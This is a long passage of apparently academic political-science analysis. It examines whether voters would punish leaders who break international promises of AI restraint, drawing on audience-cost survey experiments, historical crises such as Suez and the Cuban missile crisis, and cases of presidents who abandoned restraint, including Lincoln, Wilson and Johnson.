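A rival's behaviour would probably matter more to voters if the promise were about AI than if it were about climate. If China misses its climate target, the United States gains no protection by missing its own, and the extra emissions harm both countries. But an American president who keeps a promise of AI restraint while China secretly builds a system that could disable American nuclear forces may leave the country defenceless. Voters who reject a rival's cheating as an excuse for breaking a climate promise could easily accept it as an excuse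 for breaking one about AI.

### What a country gains by missing its target

When a country misses a climate target, its households and factories pay less for energy, and it still benefits from other countries' cuts. Tingley and Tomz describe this temptation to free-ride as the main obstacle to cooperation on climate change. But cheaper energy rarely gives a country a lead over its rivals, and certainly not one that would let it dictate to them. Other countries can also respond later with tariffs or cuts of their own, whereas a decisive strategic advantage might leave them no chance to respond.

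On climate, voters' views of the policy itself also usually give a leader reason to keep a promise. Even without a pledge, 64% of Americans in the 2018 experiment preferred a 25% cut to doing nothing, so a president who broke a climate promise would also be doing something unpopular. A safety promise about AI could have the same advantage if voters feared the technology, but a reassurance promise forbids something they may well want.

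In these experiments, the closest parallel to how voters would respond to a broken reassurance promise is therefore the response of people who wanted what breaking the promise would give them. Republicans in the studies by Casler and colleagues disapproved of a president who missed the climate target when no benefit was mentioned, but slightly preferred a candidate who offered cheap energy in exchange for missing it. Among Chaudoin's protectionists, 89% approved of a president who broke trade agreements to save American jobs.

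Climate experiments also can't show how rivals' restraint would change a leader's temptation to break an AI promise. If other countries keep their promises, a leader who defects has no excuse and might face a somewhat larger penalty from voters. But that leader would also get the largest possible lead, because nobody else is building the system.

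## How leaders avoid punishment

Most of the leaders in these experiments broke their word openly and without giving a reason. Real leaders can explain themselves, break only part of a promise, word it to allow themselves flexibility, or hide the breach. Most of the evidence on these tactics comes from abandoned threats, so it applies to AI restraint only by analogy.

### Citing new information

In 2012, the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested whether a good excuse would protect a president who abandoned a threat. Americans read a version of Tomz's invasion story in which the president never used force. Some read that the president had threatened to, but had then received new information that getting involved was not in America's interest, and that military experts agreed. Levy and colleagues report that 39% approved of this president, compared with 33% for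 one who had stayed out from the start. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a penalty. Levy and colleagues later borrowed the wording of this excuse and found that it also protected a president who broke a promise to stay out.

Levendusky and Horowitz found that how much respondents punished the president depended in large part on how competent they thought he was. That may be why the excuse works so well, since a president who responds to new facts seems sensible.

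Both experiments presented the new information to respondents as fact. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf's survey of 1,991 Americans in January 2017 was closer to real politics, because some respondents read only that the leader had cited "new intelligence" to justify backing down. In Good Authority's *If Trump backs down from his latest Iran threat*, they report that this justification eliminated Trump's entire loss of approval, among Democrats as well as Republicans. A president might therefore avoid punishment just by claiming that secret information exists. Democrats may have become less willing to take Trump's word since then.

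Evidence that a rival had cheated would be the most useful intelligence for a president who wanted to abandon AI restraint. Voters could not check it, because the president would refuse to reveal the sources and the rival would deny the charge whether or not it was true. The new AI system might already exist by the time anyone established the facts.

A leader who breaks the promise can claim that the rival broke the agreement first. Voters should accept this excuse when it is true, because keeping the promise while the rival built the forbidden system would be reckless. But a false accusation could work just as well. A rival that expects to be accused whatever it does also has less reason to keep its side of the agreement.

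### Breaking only part of the promise

Leaders who do not want to carry out a threat can often do something milder instead of nothing. Erik Lin-Greenberg called this "backing up" in *Backing up, not backing down* (2019), which examined leaders who threatened military force and then settled for a less hawkish policy, such as economic sanctions. He found that backing up reduced the audience cost.

The milder policy may not have to achieve much. Shandler argues in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* (2025) that minor cyberattacks with little practical effect can satisfy voters who expected strong military force. If so, voters are reacting largely to whether the leader looks forceful.

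A leader could break a promise of AI restraint only in part. For example, a president who had promised not to build a system for disabling nuclear forces could build only the part that finds missile submarines and call it surveillance. Voters might be as lenient as Tingley and Tomz's respondents were towards a government that made only part of its pledged emissions cuts. The rival would not be lenient, because finding the submarines may be the hardest part of destroying them. A president might also win credit for gestures that look cautious but change little, such as retiring an old model or appointing a safety board.

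### Changing the story afterwards

*Untying Hands*, a study of de-escalation, treats audience costs as dynamic, meaning that the penalty for breaking a commitment can change after the leader makes it. This can happen because the situation changes or because the leader starts to describe it differently.

A 2015 survey experiment in China tested several ways a leader might avoid punishment for making concessions in a territorial dispute. In different versions, the leader pledged economic sanctions instead of force, invoked China's "peaceful identity", cited the cost of conflict to the country's development, accepted United Nations mediation, or backed down in the face of American military threats. In most of these versions, respondents approved of the leader more than when the leader simply made a concession.

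A leader could use some of the same arguments to justify abandoning AI restraint. National development is at least as good a reason for building a powerful AI system as for backing down in a dispute over an island. An American president could say that the country has always kept the peace by staying ahead. Leaders could also invite foreign experts to look at the system and present their visit as international approval.

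A promise of AI restraint could stand for years, while a military crisis may last only days or weeks. This gives officials more time to call the promise outdated and see how the public responds. Leaders can also choose when to break it. Trager and Vavreck recall that Henry Kissinger advised Richard Nixon in 1971 to postpone the withdrawal from Vietnam, so that any bad results would come too late to affect the next election. A president could likewise wait until just after an election to approve an AI system that the promise ruled out.

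### Choosing vague words

An experiment on nuclear threats shows how much a vague threat can protect a leader. Researchers gave 1,001 Americans a scenario in which the president learned of an imminent North Korean chemical attack. In one version, the president warned that the response would be "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" and that all military options were on the table. In another, the president explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops.

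When the president retaliated without nuclear weapons, approval was lower after the explicit threat than after the vague one. Approval after the vague threat was not detectably lower than after no threat at all. Yet in a follow-up experiment, people thought a nuclear response about as likely after the vague threat as after the explicit one. They seem to have understood what the president was suggesting without treating it as a commitment.

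A vague promise of AI restraint might work the same way, leading people to expect restraint without making them feel cheated when it ends. But it may not convince a rival, since people also find more precise threats more credible. Leaders in past crises seem to have accepted this disadvantage. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) found that they generally preferred ambiguity to a clear commitment.

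Leaders can also dispute the meaning of a promise that sounded clear at the time. Levy and colleagues give the example of Abraham Lincoln, who said in his 1861 inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the Southern states. In late April, after the attack on Fort Sumter, he wrote that he did not intend to invade Virginia "as I understand the word invasion", but by July his army was fighting there.

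The terms in AI promises are easier to reinterpret than "invasion". People often use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is better than humans at almost every intellectual task. A president accused of building one could point to a few tasks that humans still do better and dispute how many exceptions "almost" allows.

Whether an AI system crosses a capability threshold depends on who tests it and how. Suppose a government has promised not to build AI that can break into a well-defended military network. Its testers might give a system an hour and no special tools, and truthfully report that it failed. The same system might succeed with a week, better tools and a hundred copies working together. Developers could also divide the forbidden ability between two systems, neither of which could do the job alone.

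### Breaking the promise in secret

A president could avoid the argument over definitions by classifying the project, or by buying the system from a company if the promise covered only what the government builds. If the promise covered companies too, the president could still claim not to have known what they were doing.

The ability to keep secrets makes even an honest leader's promise less convincing. A government that controls its media can break promises more freely, but foreign leaders then have less reason to believe that public opinion constrains it. Democracies have a similar problem with classified AI projects. A rival that knows American voters could not see a breach will not rely much on them to punish one, even if the president is keeping the promise.

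If the other ways of avoiding punishment work as well as the experiments suggest, a president may have little need to hide a breach from voters. The better reason for secrecy is that a rival who learned of the project might attack or start its own before the system was ready. Hiding the project from the rival also means hiding it from voters. If a journalist exposes it two years in, the president will find it much harder to claim good reasons for changing course than one who broke the promise openly. The system might be working by then, though, and voters might judge the president less harshly if the project had succeeded.

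### Support from party leaders and experts

Voters rarely judge a leader's excuse entirely for themselves. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf warned that their experiment left out the reactions of Congress and the media, which had mattered when Trump called off a strike on Iran in June 2019. Iran had shot down an American drone, and Trump said the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Members of Congress from both parties said he looked weak, while Senator Lindsey Graham called him "measured and thoughtful". The researchers thought that allies like Graham would probably give Trump enough political cover to back down again, but they did not test this.

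Trager and Vavreck concluded that politicians in Congress have an incentive to act as people expect their party to act, while presidents have an incentive to do the opposite. If the same holds for AI, a president from the more cautious party would have an advantage in Congress as well as with voters. The opposition would favour a stronger military, so it could hardly object to the new system, and many of the president's own supporters would stay loyal.

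A president could also easily find experts to endorse the decision, because many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that would profit from building the system. Other experts would object, but voters might then see an ordinary disagreement among specialists instead of a broken promise.

### A promise not to train above a threshold

Suppose a president promises that the United States will not train any AI system with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. The numerical limit makes this about as clear as a promise of AI restraint can be. Two years later, advisers want a system that would have taken 3 × 10²⁷ operations to train at the time of the promise.

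Leaders may be able to get the system they want without breaking the promise. If better methods halve the computing needed every year, the same system now takes 0.75 × 10²⁷ operations, which is within the promised limit. The president can build it and keep the promise to the letter, but the rival still faces the system it feared.

If methods have not improved, the government could train four systems with 0.9 × 10²⁷ operations each and have them work together. Training them would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations in total, but no single system would exceed the limit. Officials could instead define "training" to exclude the computing that earlier models use to write practice problems for the new one. If that computing makes up two-thirds of the total, the official figure falls from 3 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁷. An opposition politician who objected to either method would have to explain to voters how engineers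 count computing operations.

The president could also interpret the words "the United States" narrowly. A private company could then train the system, or an allied government could train it on its own territory and share the result. If neither was willing, the military could train it in a classified data centre.

Finally, the president could announce on television that, according to American intelligence, China has already passed 10²⁷. The president would add that the United States will therefore train one system above the limit, for defensive purposes only, and return to the limit as soon as China does. This is the only version in which the president openly admits to exceeding the limit, but it may also be the easiest to defend, because it combines new information with a partial breach and voters can follow it without technical knowledge.

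### What could close these escapes

Better definitions would prevent much of the creative counting. The promise could cover all the computing that contributes to a system, including computing used for practice material and for any other systems that work with it, and could apply to companies and to training abroad. It could also lower the limit over time as methods improve, but someone would have to decide by how much, and a president who wanted a higher limit could pressure them. Better definitions would not expose a secret project or a false accusation against a rival.

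Outside inspectors with access to data centres in both countries might discover a secret American project, and they could check whether China had really passed the limit. This would make a false accusation harder to sustain while leaving a president free to respond to real cheating. But inspectors can check only the places they know about. A president could reply that American intelligence had found a hidden data centre the inspectors had missed, and voters would again have to decide whether to believe the president.

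Opposition parties have an interest in exposing a leader's failures. Governments tend to face more opposition in democracies with more major parties, and the public is more likely to hear about their mistakes abroad. In the United States, more than fifty years of polling show that presidents lose approval when Congress investigates the executive branch more actively. A survey experiment also found that accusations of misconduct from a congressional committee did more damage than identical accusations that did not come from Congress. A committee could therefore make breaking an AI promise much more damaging for a president, but only if its members wanted to. They might not if the president's party controlled the committee, or if the opposition also wanted the AI system.

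Whistleblowers and journalists can expose a broken promise without a majority in Congress. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* identifies a free press as one of the important influences on the size of audience costs, along with the rules for appointing and removing leaders and any history of rivalry between the countries. Training a very large system takes many engineers, and any of them could tell a reporter that it had exceeded the limit. But an engineer who reveals a classified project risks prison, and a patriotic one may consider alerting the rival worse than breaking the promise. The engineers are also unlikely to know whether the intelligence about China was true.

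All of these safeguards help voters find out what their leader has done. They would make little difference if a president announced the breach and said that the system was worth more to the country than the promise. Inspectors could confirm the breach and newspapers could reprint the original speech, but neither would change the minds of voters who wanted the system.

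## Historical evidence against audience costs

Survey respondents usually think less of a leader who abandons a threat, but scholars who have searched the records of real crises have found little evidence that the public punishes leaders for doing so. Unlike surveys, these records can show what leaders did when their own careers were at risk and how their adversaries reacted.

### Trachtenberg's twelve crises

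In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), the historian Marc Trachtenberg studied great-power crises that had a democracy on at least one side and ended without war. If democratic leaders can win crises by committing themselves in public, the effect should appear in these cases. Course notes on his article, *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, list twelve crises, from a European war scare in 1875 to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

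Trachtenberg looked in the diplomatic record for signs that democratic leaders had spoken publicly to make it harder for themselves to back down. He gave more weight to whether their adversaries understood that these leaders could no longer retreat, because the theory depends on it.

In the Eastern Crisis of 1877–78, Russia defeated the Ottoman Empire and dictated peace terms that Britain refused to accept. Benjamin Disraeli's government signaled that Britain might fight, and Russia gave up some of its gains at the Congress of Berlin. Trachtenberg argues that British voters had little to do with the outcome. Disraeli did not want to retreat unless the terms improved, and he had made no precise commitment that anyone could accuse him of breaking. The Russian ambassador in London, Shuvalov, advised his government not to let Britain's warlike speeches provoke it.

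The political scientist Branislav Slantchev replied to Trachtenberg in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (2012), part of a *Security Studies* symposium titled *Do audience costs exist?* He points out that even if the Russians expected Britain to fight over the original terms, they still had to work out how much to concede, and Disraeli's public stance may have helped them decide. He also objects that one ambassador's advice is weak evidence of what the government in St Petersburg believed. These are fair reasons to doubt Trachtenberg's reading, but they don't show that fear of British voters influenced the Russians.

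The Fashoda crisis of 1898 seems to fit the theory better. A French expedition had reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in a region that Britain meant to control. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his diplomatic correspondence with France during the dispute. Politicians responded with such angry speeches that Salisbury could no longer make even minor concessions, and France gave way.

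Trachtenberg thinks Salisbury was instead trying to calm the public. Salisbury had complained that English opinion was "extremely overexcited" and hoped people would settle down once they knew the facts. Trachtenberg also thinks France was so much weaker that it should never have started the confrontation, and that it did so only because it irrationally overlooked its weakness. Snyder and Borghard add that before Salisbury published anything, the British public was furious and hardliners in the cabinet were pressing him to stand firm, so he would have had trouble retreating even if he had kept the letters secret.

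In *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, a longer version of his reply, Slantchev agrees that British military moves, not the speeches or the letters, forced France to back down. But he doubts that the French were irrational. Their parliament had voted 477 to 18 to fund the expedition, and with Russian support France might have obtained an international conference on Egypt. Public opinion did restrict Salisbury at Fashoda, but neither scholar thinks this is why he won.

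The government most clearly punished in these crises was not democratic. In 1911, the German foreign secretary, Kiderlen, stirred up nationalist feeling at home to strengthen his position in a dispute over Morocco. When Germany then accepted what many Germans saw as a humiliating defeat, the government suffered heavy political damage. An audience can therefore punish a leader who raises its hopes and then retreats, but Kiderlen's tactic did not get Germany what it wanted.

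Trachtenberg concluded that democratic leaders generally avoid creating audience costs and that adversaries take little notice when leaders do create them. He thought factors such as military preparations, information from spies and unexpected moves by third countries explained the outcomes better. Slantchev accepts that such factors often matter more, but he thinks Trachtenberg's two conclusions about audience costs contradict each other. If leaders avoid public commitments because they would be hard to abandon, it is strange that adversaries ignore them, and if adversaries are right to do so, leaders have no need to avoid making them.

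Both claims could be true if the penalty is modest. A leader who expects to lose a few points of approval has a reason to stay vague, but an adversary deciding whether to risk a war would be unwise to rely on those few points.

### Snyder and Borghard on crises since 1945

Opinion polls show more directly what voters thought. Snyder and Borghard examined crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states, and studied in detail those that seemed most favourable to the theory. These involved a clear ultimatum, public concern about national credibility, or a leader who seemed trapped by his own words.

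"The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound" (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) found hardly any sign that audience costs mattered, and gave four reasons. Leaders seldom make threats so clear that they can't back down. Voters care more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches what the leader said. Voters also care about national honour, but they feel humiliated by another state's challenge whether or not their leader threatened to resist it. And authoritarian governments that receive threats don't reason about democratic voters as the theory requires.

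Their clearest case is the Suez crisis. In July 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British- and French-owned company had been running. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt. They then gave Israel and Egypt 12 hours to withdraw from the canal, demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it, and threatened to intervene with whatever force was necessary.

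Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force at the northern end of the canal, but the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to credit while the pound was already in trouble. On 6 November, a week after the ultimatum, the two governments began to withdraw.

If voters punish leaders for empty threats, British voters should have punished Prime Minister Anthony Eden severely. But more Britons had opposed the ultimatum than supported it.

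| Question put to the British public in 1956 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Should Britain give Egypt an ultimatum? (September) | 34% | 49% |
| Is Britain right to take military action? (1–2 November) | 37% | 44% |
| Was Britain right to take military action? (December) | 49% | 36% |
| Was Britain right to accept the ceasefire? (December) | 53% | 34% |

The opposition Labour Party attacked Eden for using force, not for stopping. Others attacked him for lying to Parliament about the arrangement with Israel. Fifteen members of his own party abstained in a confidence vote, but they had wanted a harder line from the start. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, although some hawkish colleagues may have encouraged him to go. His party increased its majority at the next election.

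British opinion affected Nasser in the opposite way to what the theory predicts. After seeing film of a huge anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square, he cancelled his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. He seems to have concluded that voters would stop Eden from carrying out the threat, rather than punish him for abandoning it.

Suez is better evidence against a severe penalty than against a mild one. In August, 59% of Britons approved of the government's handling of the canal dispute. Just after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how Eden had handled the situation in the Middle East. The questions differed and much had happened in between, so a small inconsistency cost could easily be hidden in those figures, particularly if many people were relieved that the fighting had stopped.

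Eden had also carried out part of the threat. Snyder and Borghard follow Tomz in arguing that a token use of force should only have made his position worse. But Lin-Greenberg's work on "backing up" suggests this may have reduced the penalty.

Voters turned against Jimmy Carter after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in November 1979. Carter threatened military action the following April, attempted a rescue that failed, and never carried out a military strike. But in January, 58% of Americans already said he should have taken stronger action, so he was losing support over his policy well before he made the threat. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that he had failed to act on his threats. They acknowledge that pollsters never asked about this, so some voters may have minded without anyone recording it.

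The best evidence for audience costs in their study comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962, John F. Kennedy warned the Soviet Union not to put offensive missiles in Cuba. When the missiles turned up, he told his advisers that he should have said the United States didn't care, because doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks. He and his brother Robert later agreed that the president would have been impeached if he had not acted.

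It is unclear whether Kennedy worried that voters would remember his warning or that the Soviets would. Before anyone knew about the missiles, 70% of Americans wanted tougher measures against Cuba, so he would have been in political danger even if he had given no warning. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, does not seem to have thought much about this danger. His foreign minister had told him that the missiles would cause a political explosion in the United States, but Khrushchev sent them anyway.

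In 1959 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published his correspondence with China about their disputed border, and the Indian public was outraged. Snyder and Borghard argue that this committed him only to the uncompromising policy he already preferred. They also cite scholars who think Mao did not understand how public opinion could constrain an Indian government. Slantchev argues that the opposition forced Nehru to publish, that the outcry ruled out concessions, and that China attacked in 1962 because it recognised that he could not compromise. If Slantchev is right, a foreign government can correctly judge that voters will not let a leader compromise, and go to war as a result.

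### Whether threats by democracies succeed more often

Several statistical studies had seemed to support the theory by showing that democracies did better in crises or met less resistance. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) re-examined the data behind these studies and found that the standard datasets contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind.

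A dataset of military disputes might include a clash between patrol boats in which neither government demanded anything. If the weaker state does not retaliate, a researcher could count this as a success for the stronger state, even though the stronger state made no threat. Downes and Sechser used a dataset of actual coercive threats and found that democracies were no more successful than other states. Their criticism of dispute data also weakens Weeks's comparison of regimes, which relied on such data.

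This is a serious problem for the claim that democracies have an advantage, but a smaller one for audience costs in general. Slantchev notes that nothing in Fearon's formal model makes democratic leaders more vulnerable to punishment than autocrats. Fearon added that difference as a plausible hypothesis.

Some democracies may also be much better than others at holding leaders to their word. Potter and Baum analysed 35 years of military disputes and found that leaders' threats worked better in countries with both a strong opposition and widespread access to the media. But they too relied on records of disputes, so some of Downes and Sechser's doubts may apply to their findings.

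### Why real punishment might be rare

A large penalty could almost never appear in the historical record, because leaders who expect it will avoid it. Schultz (2001) called this strategic selection. Suppose thirty leaders are tempted to make an empty threat. Ten would lose 2 points of approval for abandoning it, ten would lose 10, and ten would lose 30, for an average penalty of 14 points.

Suppose that eight leaders in the first group, three in the second and none in the third make the threat and then abandon it. A historian who studied all eleven would find an average penalty of about 4 points. Even after measuring each case correctly, the historian would miss most of the penalty, because the leaders with the most to lose either made no threat or carried it out. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) note in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that, because of this problem, researchers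 have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science.

Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders do sometimes abandon threats, and that the theory holds only if they run a real risk of punishment when they do. Fearon's model supports them up to a point. In its worked example, every bluffer eventually gives up unless the other side gives up first. But two-thirds of them plan to give up in the first five weeks, when the penalty for backing down is at most half what it would be at the end. So the theory predicts that we should see some punishment, most of it fairly mild.

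However, selection cannot explain everything Snyder and Borghard found. Eden did abandon a very clear ultimatum, and his critics hardly mentioned the inconsistency. Selection also does not explain why Khrushchev paid so little attention to American politics.

Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, question whether documents could reveal the mechanism at all. A leader who made a speech to tie his own hands would have good reason not to write this down, since voters might not punish him for backing down if they found out. Leaders may also sense that a public retreat would hurt them without putting the thought into words. This weakens Trachtenberg's conclusions about what Salisbury and others intended. But it doesn't affect the evidence from the Suez opinion polls, and Kennedy's recorded conversations show that leaders do sometimes discuss their fear of punishment in private.

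### Estimating the penalty from how countries behave

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to get around the selection problem by estimating the penalty from the choices countries make to avoid it. In their model, two countries decide each month whether to behave peacefully, make a threat or attack. The more hostile of the two choices determines whether they start the next month at peace, in a crisis or at war. A country that de-escalates while the other stands firm incurs an audience cost. Both look ahead, so a country might accept this cost now in return for lasting peace.

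Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco fitted the model to monthly records of disputes between 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. For each country, they looked for the audience cost that would make its actual behaviour most likely, after allowing for factors such as military strength, trade and wealth. How often a country started disputes and how often it backed down once it was in one were especially informative.

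The method allowed for countries to benefit from backing down, but every estimate was a penalty. Democracies had larger penalties on average, though some autocracies, such as Belarus and Turkmenistan, also had large ones.

They then used the model to predict what would happen if one country's penalty increased. In 78% of cases, that country would back down less often, and in 75% its opponent would back down more often. The country would also start more disputes in 81% of cases, because it could expect to win them, but its opponent would usually start fewer. If the penalties increased on both sides, peace would become more likely in 80% of the pairs.

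This is the best available answer to the claim that audience costs are negligible, but it depends on many assumptions. The percentages describe how countries behave in the model, so they are only as reliable as its assumptions about how governments think. The estimates also cover whatever a country loses by backing down first, even if its leader never said anything in public. Those losses could include damage to its reputation abroad as well as anger at home. Snyder and Borghard could therefore accept every estimate and still argue that voters care little about broken threats.

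Countries with long-standing rivals had smaller penalties, which is discouraging for an AI agreement between the United States and China. Democracies with rivals had penalties about as large as those of autocracies with legal procedures for removing a leader, such as China. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters give their leaders more freedom when dealing with a rival. If voters extend this freedom to broken promises, the penalty would be smallest between the United States and China, where a reassurance promise matters most.

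### What carries over to promises of restraint

Snyder and Borghard examined only threats and took no position on promises. Levy and colleagues reason that if voters value consistency, they should punish leaders for abandoning a threat or breaking a promise. By the same reasoning, if voters hardly notice when a leader abandons an ultimatum, they may not care much about a broken promise of AI restraint.

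The finding that voters care more about substance than consistency holds up best against the replies. It rests more on polls and parliamentary debates than on guesses about leaders' motives, and it agrees with Chaudoin's experiments on trade. It does not prove that voters would never punish inconsistency. Ashworth and Ramsay showed that voters who care only about results could still benefit from punishing leaders who start a crisis and then back down, though there is no sign that voters followed such a rule at Suez.

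Eden broke his word but escaped serious punishment because more of the public preferred what he did instead. A president who broke a reassurance promise to gain a popular military lead would be in much the same position. One who broke a safety promise might be more like Carter, whom voters punished for departing from the policy they preferred.

Leaders can also change what voters prefer. Slantchev suggests that audience costs may arise when a leader persuades the public that a firm policy is necessary and then abandons it. Nehru's publication of the letters, for example, seems to have convinced Indians that China was an aggressor. A president who spends years explaining why an AI system is too dangerous to build may likewise convince voters. The president would then face a policy effect rather than an inconsistency cost, but defection could be just as unpopular. This would be harder with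 a reassurance promise, because a president who explains why a system frightens China also tells voters how powerful it would make their own country.

Voters' concern for national honour probably works against restraint. The British felt humiliated when Nasser took the Suez Canal, months before Eden threatened him. Americans might feel the same if China overtook them in AI, and a president's earlier promise to hold back would not lessen the humiliation.

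Leaders' preference for vague threats tells us less about promises of AI restraint. Leaders often keep threats vague because a clear one could provoke the adversary or encourage a reckless ally to start a fight. Baum (2004) also argues in *Going Private* that presidents tend to give up the advantages of committing publicly when the stakes are modest. Neither reason applies to a promise not to build an AI system, because a clear promise provokes nobody and the stakes are high. A rival therefore has more reason to be suspicious of a vague promise than of a vague threat.

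Khrushchev's indifference to American politics may also be a poor guide to how China would judge an AI agreement. He consulted no experts on the United States, and once a crisis began, each side had only days to interpret the other. A government considering an AI agreement could study American voters for years. Even in 1980, Iranian officials knew when Americans would vote and how the hostage crisis was affecting Carter's chances. But a careful Chinese analyst who studied these crises would find little reason to trust American voters to enforce a promise to China.

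Iran's 1946 promise to the Soviet Union is a closer parallel to a reassurance promise than any of these threats. Soviet troops were occupying northern Iran, and Trachtenberg credits American threats with getting them out. Slantchev, drawing on research in Soviet archives, argues that they left because Iran had agreed to a joint oil company. The promise was useful only while the Soviets could still put pressure on Iran. Once the troops had gone, the newly elected Iranian parliament, the domestic audience that might have enforced the deal, refused to honour it.

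This was a commitment problem, which audience costs may be poorly suited to solving. According to *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* (2016), audience costs can help when states are unsure of each other's intentions, but theory gives no reason to expect them to matter when the main difficulty is that a state cannot commit itself. The penalty for breaking a promise of AI restraint would therefore have to be large enough to change the later decision about whether to build the system, since proof of the president's sincerity would not be enough.

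The selection problem applies to promises as much as to threats. Leaders who would suffer most for breaking a promise of restraint will tend to keep it, or never make it. Those who did break one, such as Woodrow Wilson and Lyndon Johnson, may therefore have had the best reasons to expect voters to forgive them.

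## Leaders who broke promises of restraint

Four American cases show what happened after presidents abandoned restraint that voters had reason to expect. Abraham Lincoln said in 1861 that there would be no invasion of the South. Woodrow Wilson won re-election in 1916 on having kept the country out of war, then asked Congress to declare war five months later. Lyndon Johnson assured voters in 1964 that he would not send Americans to do South Vietnam's fighting. John F. Kennedy resumed nuclear testing in 1961 after a pause of almost three years.

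These cases can show that a president may abandon restraint without losing much support, and what helped him do it. The selection problem prevents them from showing how often promises hold. They also cannot isolate an inconsistency cost, as the experiments on backing in can, because we cannot observe how voters would have reacted if Johnson had sent the same troops to Vietnam without first making a promise.

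### Lincoln and the invasion of the South

By Lincoln's inauguration in March 1861, seven states had declared that they were leaving the Union. He said that he would hold federal property and collect import duties, and promised no invasion beyond what those tasks required. This promise was narrow, because the seceding states had already seized federal forts and customs houses, and retaking them could have justified a good deal of fighting.

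After the attack on Fort Sumter in April, Lincoln at first imposed only a blockade. Levy and colleagues say he changed course in late June, when he held two councils of war to authorise an attack on Southern forces in Virginia. On 4 July he told Congress that the South had started the conflict and forced him to respond.

No opinion polls recorded what Northerners thought, but newspapers were urging the army to advance on the Confederate capital. The Union lost the first major battle, at Manassas, and Lincoln then signed a law to raise half a million soldiers. Democrats gained more than two dozen House seats in 1862, but by then voters were also judging emancipation, arrests without trial and a war that was going badly. Lincoln won 55% of the vote in 1864.

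Southerners had the most reason to feel deceived, and they reacted before the invasion began. Four more states left the Union after Lincoln called up the militia in April. But people in the seceded states no longer voted in U.S. elections, and most of the voters who could remove Lincoln wanted the Union to win. Foreigners whom a promise of AI restraint is meant to reassure would also have no vote on whether to remove the leader who broke it.

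### Wilson and the First World War

"He kept us out of war" was a slogan about Wilson's record and did not commit him to anything. But he encouraged voters to expect that he would continue to keep the country out of war by warning that a Republican victory would draw it into the European conflict. That expectation may well have kept him in office, since he would have lost if about 2,000 Californians had switched their votes.

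In April 1916, after a German submarine torpedoed a passenger ferry, Wilson had also threatened to break off relations unless Germany stopped attacking such ships without warning. Germany agreed, but announced in January 1917 that it would resume unrestricted attacks. Newspapers then published a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States, and submarines sank several American ships. On 2 April, Wilson asked Congress to declare war, arguing that neutrality was no longer possible and that Germany was in effect already fighting the United States.

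A voter who valued consistency could therefore have found fault with Wilson whatever he did. Staying out would have honoured the campaign slogan but made his warnings to Germany look empty. The Senate voted for war by 82 to 6 and the House by 373 to 50. House members faced re-election the next year, so few of those who voted for war can have expected voters to punish them severely for it.

Wilson's party lost both houses of Congress in November 1918, after he had asked voters to keep it in control. A broken promise is only one possible reason. Midwestern farmers were angry that the government had controlled the price of wheat but not of cotton, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. The Democrats lost in a landslide in 1920, but that election followed high inflation, a wave of strikes and a long fight over the League of Nations, and Wilson was not on the ballot.

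In 1937, when Gallup first asked Americans about the decision to enter the First World War, about 70% of those with an opinion called it a mistake. Twenty years after the decision, their regret came too late to affect Wilson, and the question was about the war rather than what he had led people to expect in 1916.

### Johnson and Vietnam

Johnson made a clearer commitment than Wilson. In Akron, Ohio, two weeks before the 1964 election, he said he was not about to send Americans thousands of miles from home "to do what Asian boys ought to be doing for themselves". He had also promised not to abandon South Vietnam, where he already had more than 20,000 military personnel, officially as advisers. His opponent, Barry Goldwater, seemed much more willing to widen the war. Johnson won 61% of the vote.

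Early in 1965 the South Vietnamese army was losing, and communist forces attacked an American base at Pleiku. Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign and in March sent marines to guard an airfield. In April he secretly allowed them to go on the offensive. In the order, National Security Action Memorandum 328, he told officials to avoid premature publicity and to present the changes as gradual and "wholly consistent with existing policy".

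This order is some of the best evidence in the four cases that a president feared the appearance of inconsistency. Johnson still sent the troops, but the fear led him to conceal how much he was changing policy. When he announced a large troop increase in July, he defended it by citing an older commitment, saying that three presidents had promised to help defend South Vietnam.

Americans mostly accepted Johnson's decision to send troops to Vietnam at first. In August 1965, Gallup found that 24% thought sending them had been a mistake, while about 60% did not. Roughly 65% approved of Johnson's performance. Anger at the broken promise should have been easiest to see then, because the campaign speeches were less than a year old and the deployment was highly visible.

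Support fell as the war went on. In October 1967, 47% called the war a mistake and 44% did not, and by August 1968 the figures were 53% and 35%. Annual American deaths rose from under 2,000 in 1965 to more than 16,000 in 1968, with no victory in sight. Johnson's approval had dropped to about 36% by March 1968, when he announced he would not run again.

Comparing Vietnam with Korea helps separate anger at a broken promise from anger at casualties. Harry Truman had not campaigned on keeping American troops out of Korea, yet the political scientist John Mueller found that support for both wars declined in much the same way, falling by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. If the broken promise had been a major cause of Johnson's trouble, support for the war in Vietnam should have fallen faster than support for the war in Korea.

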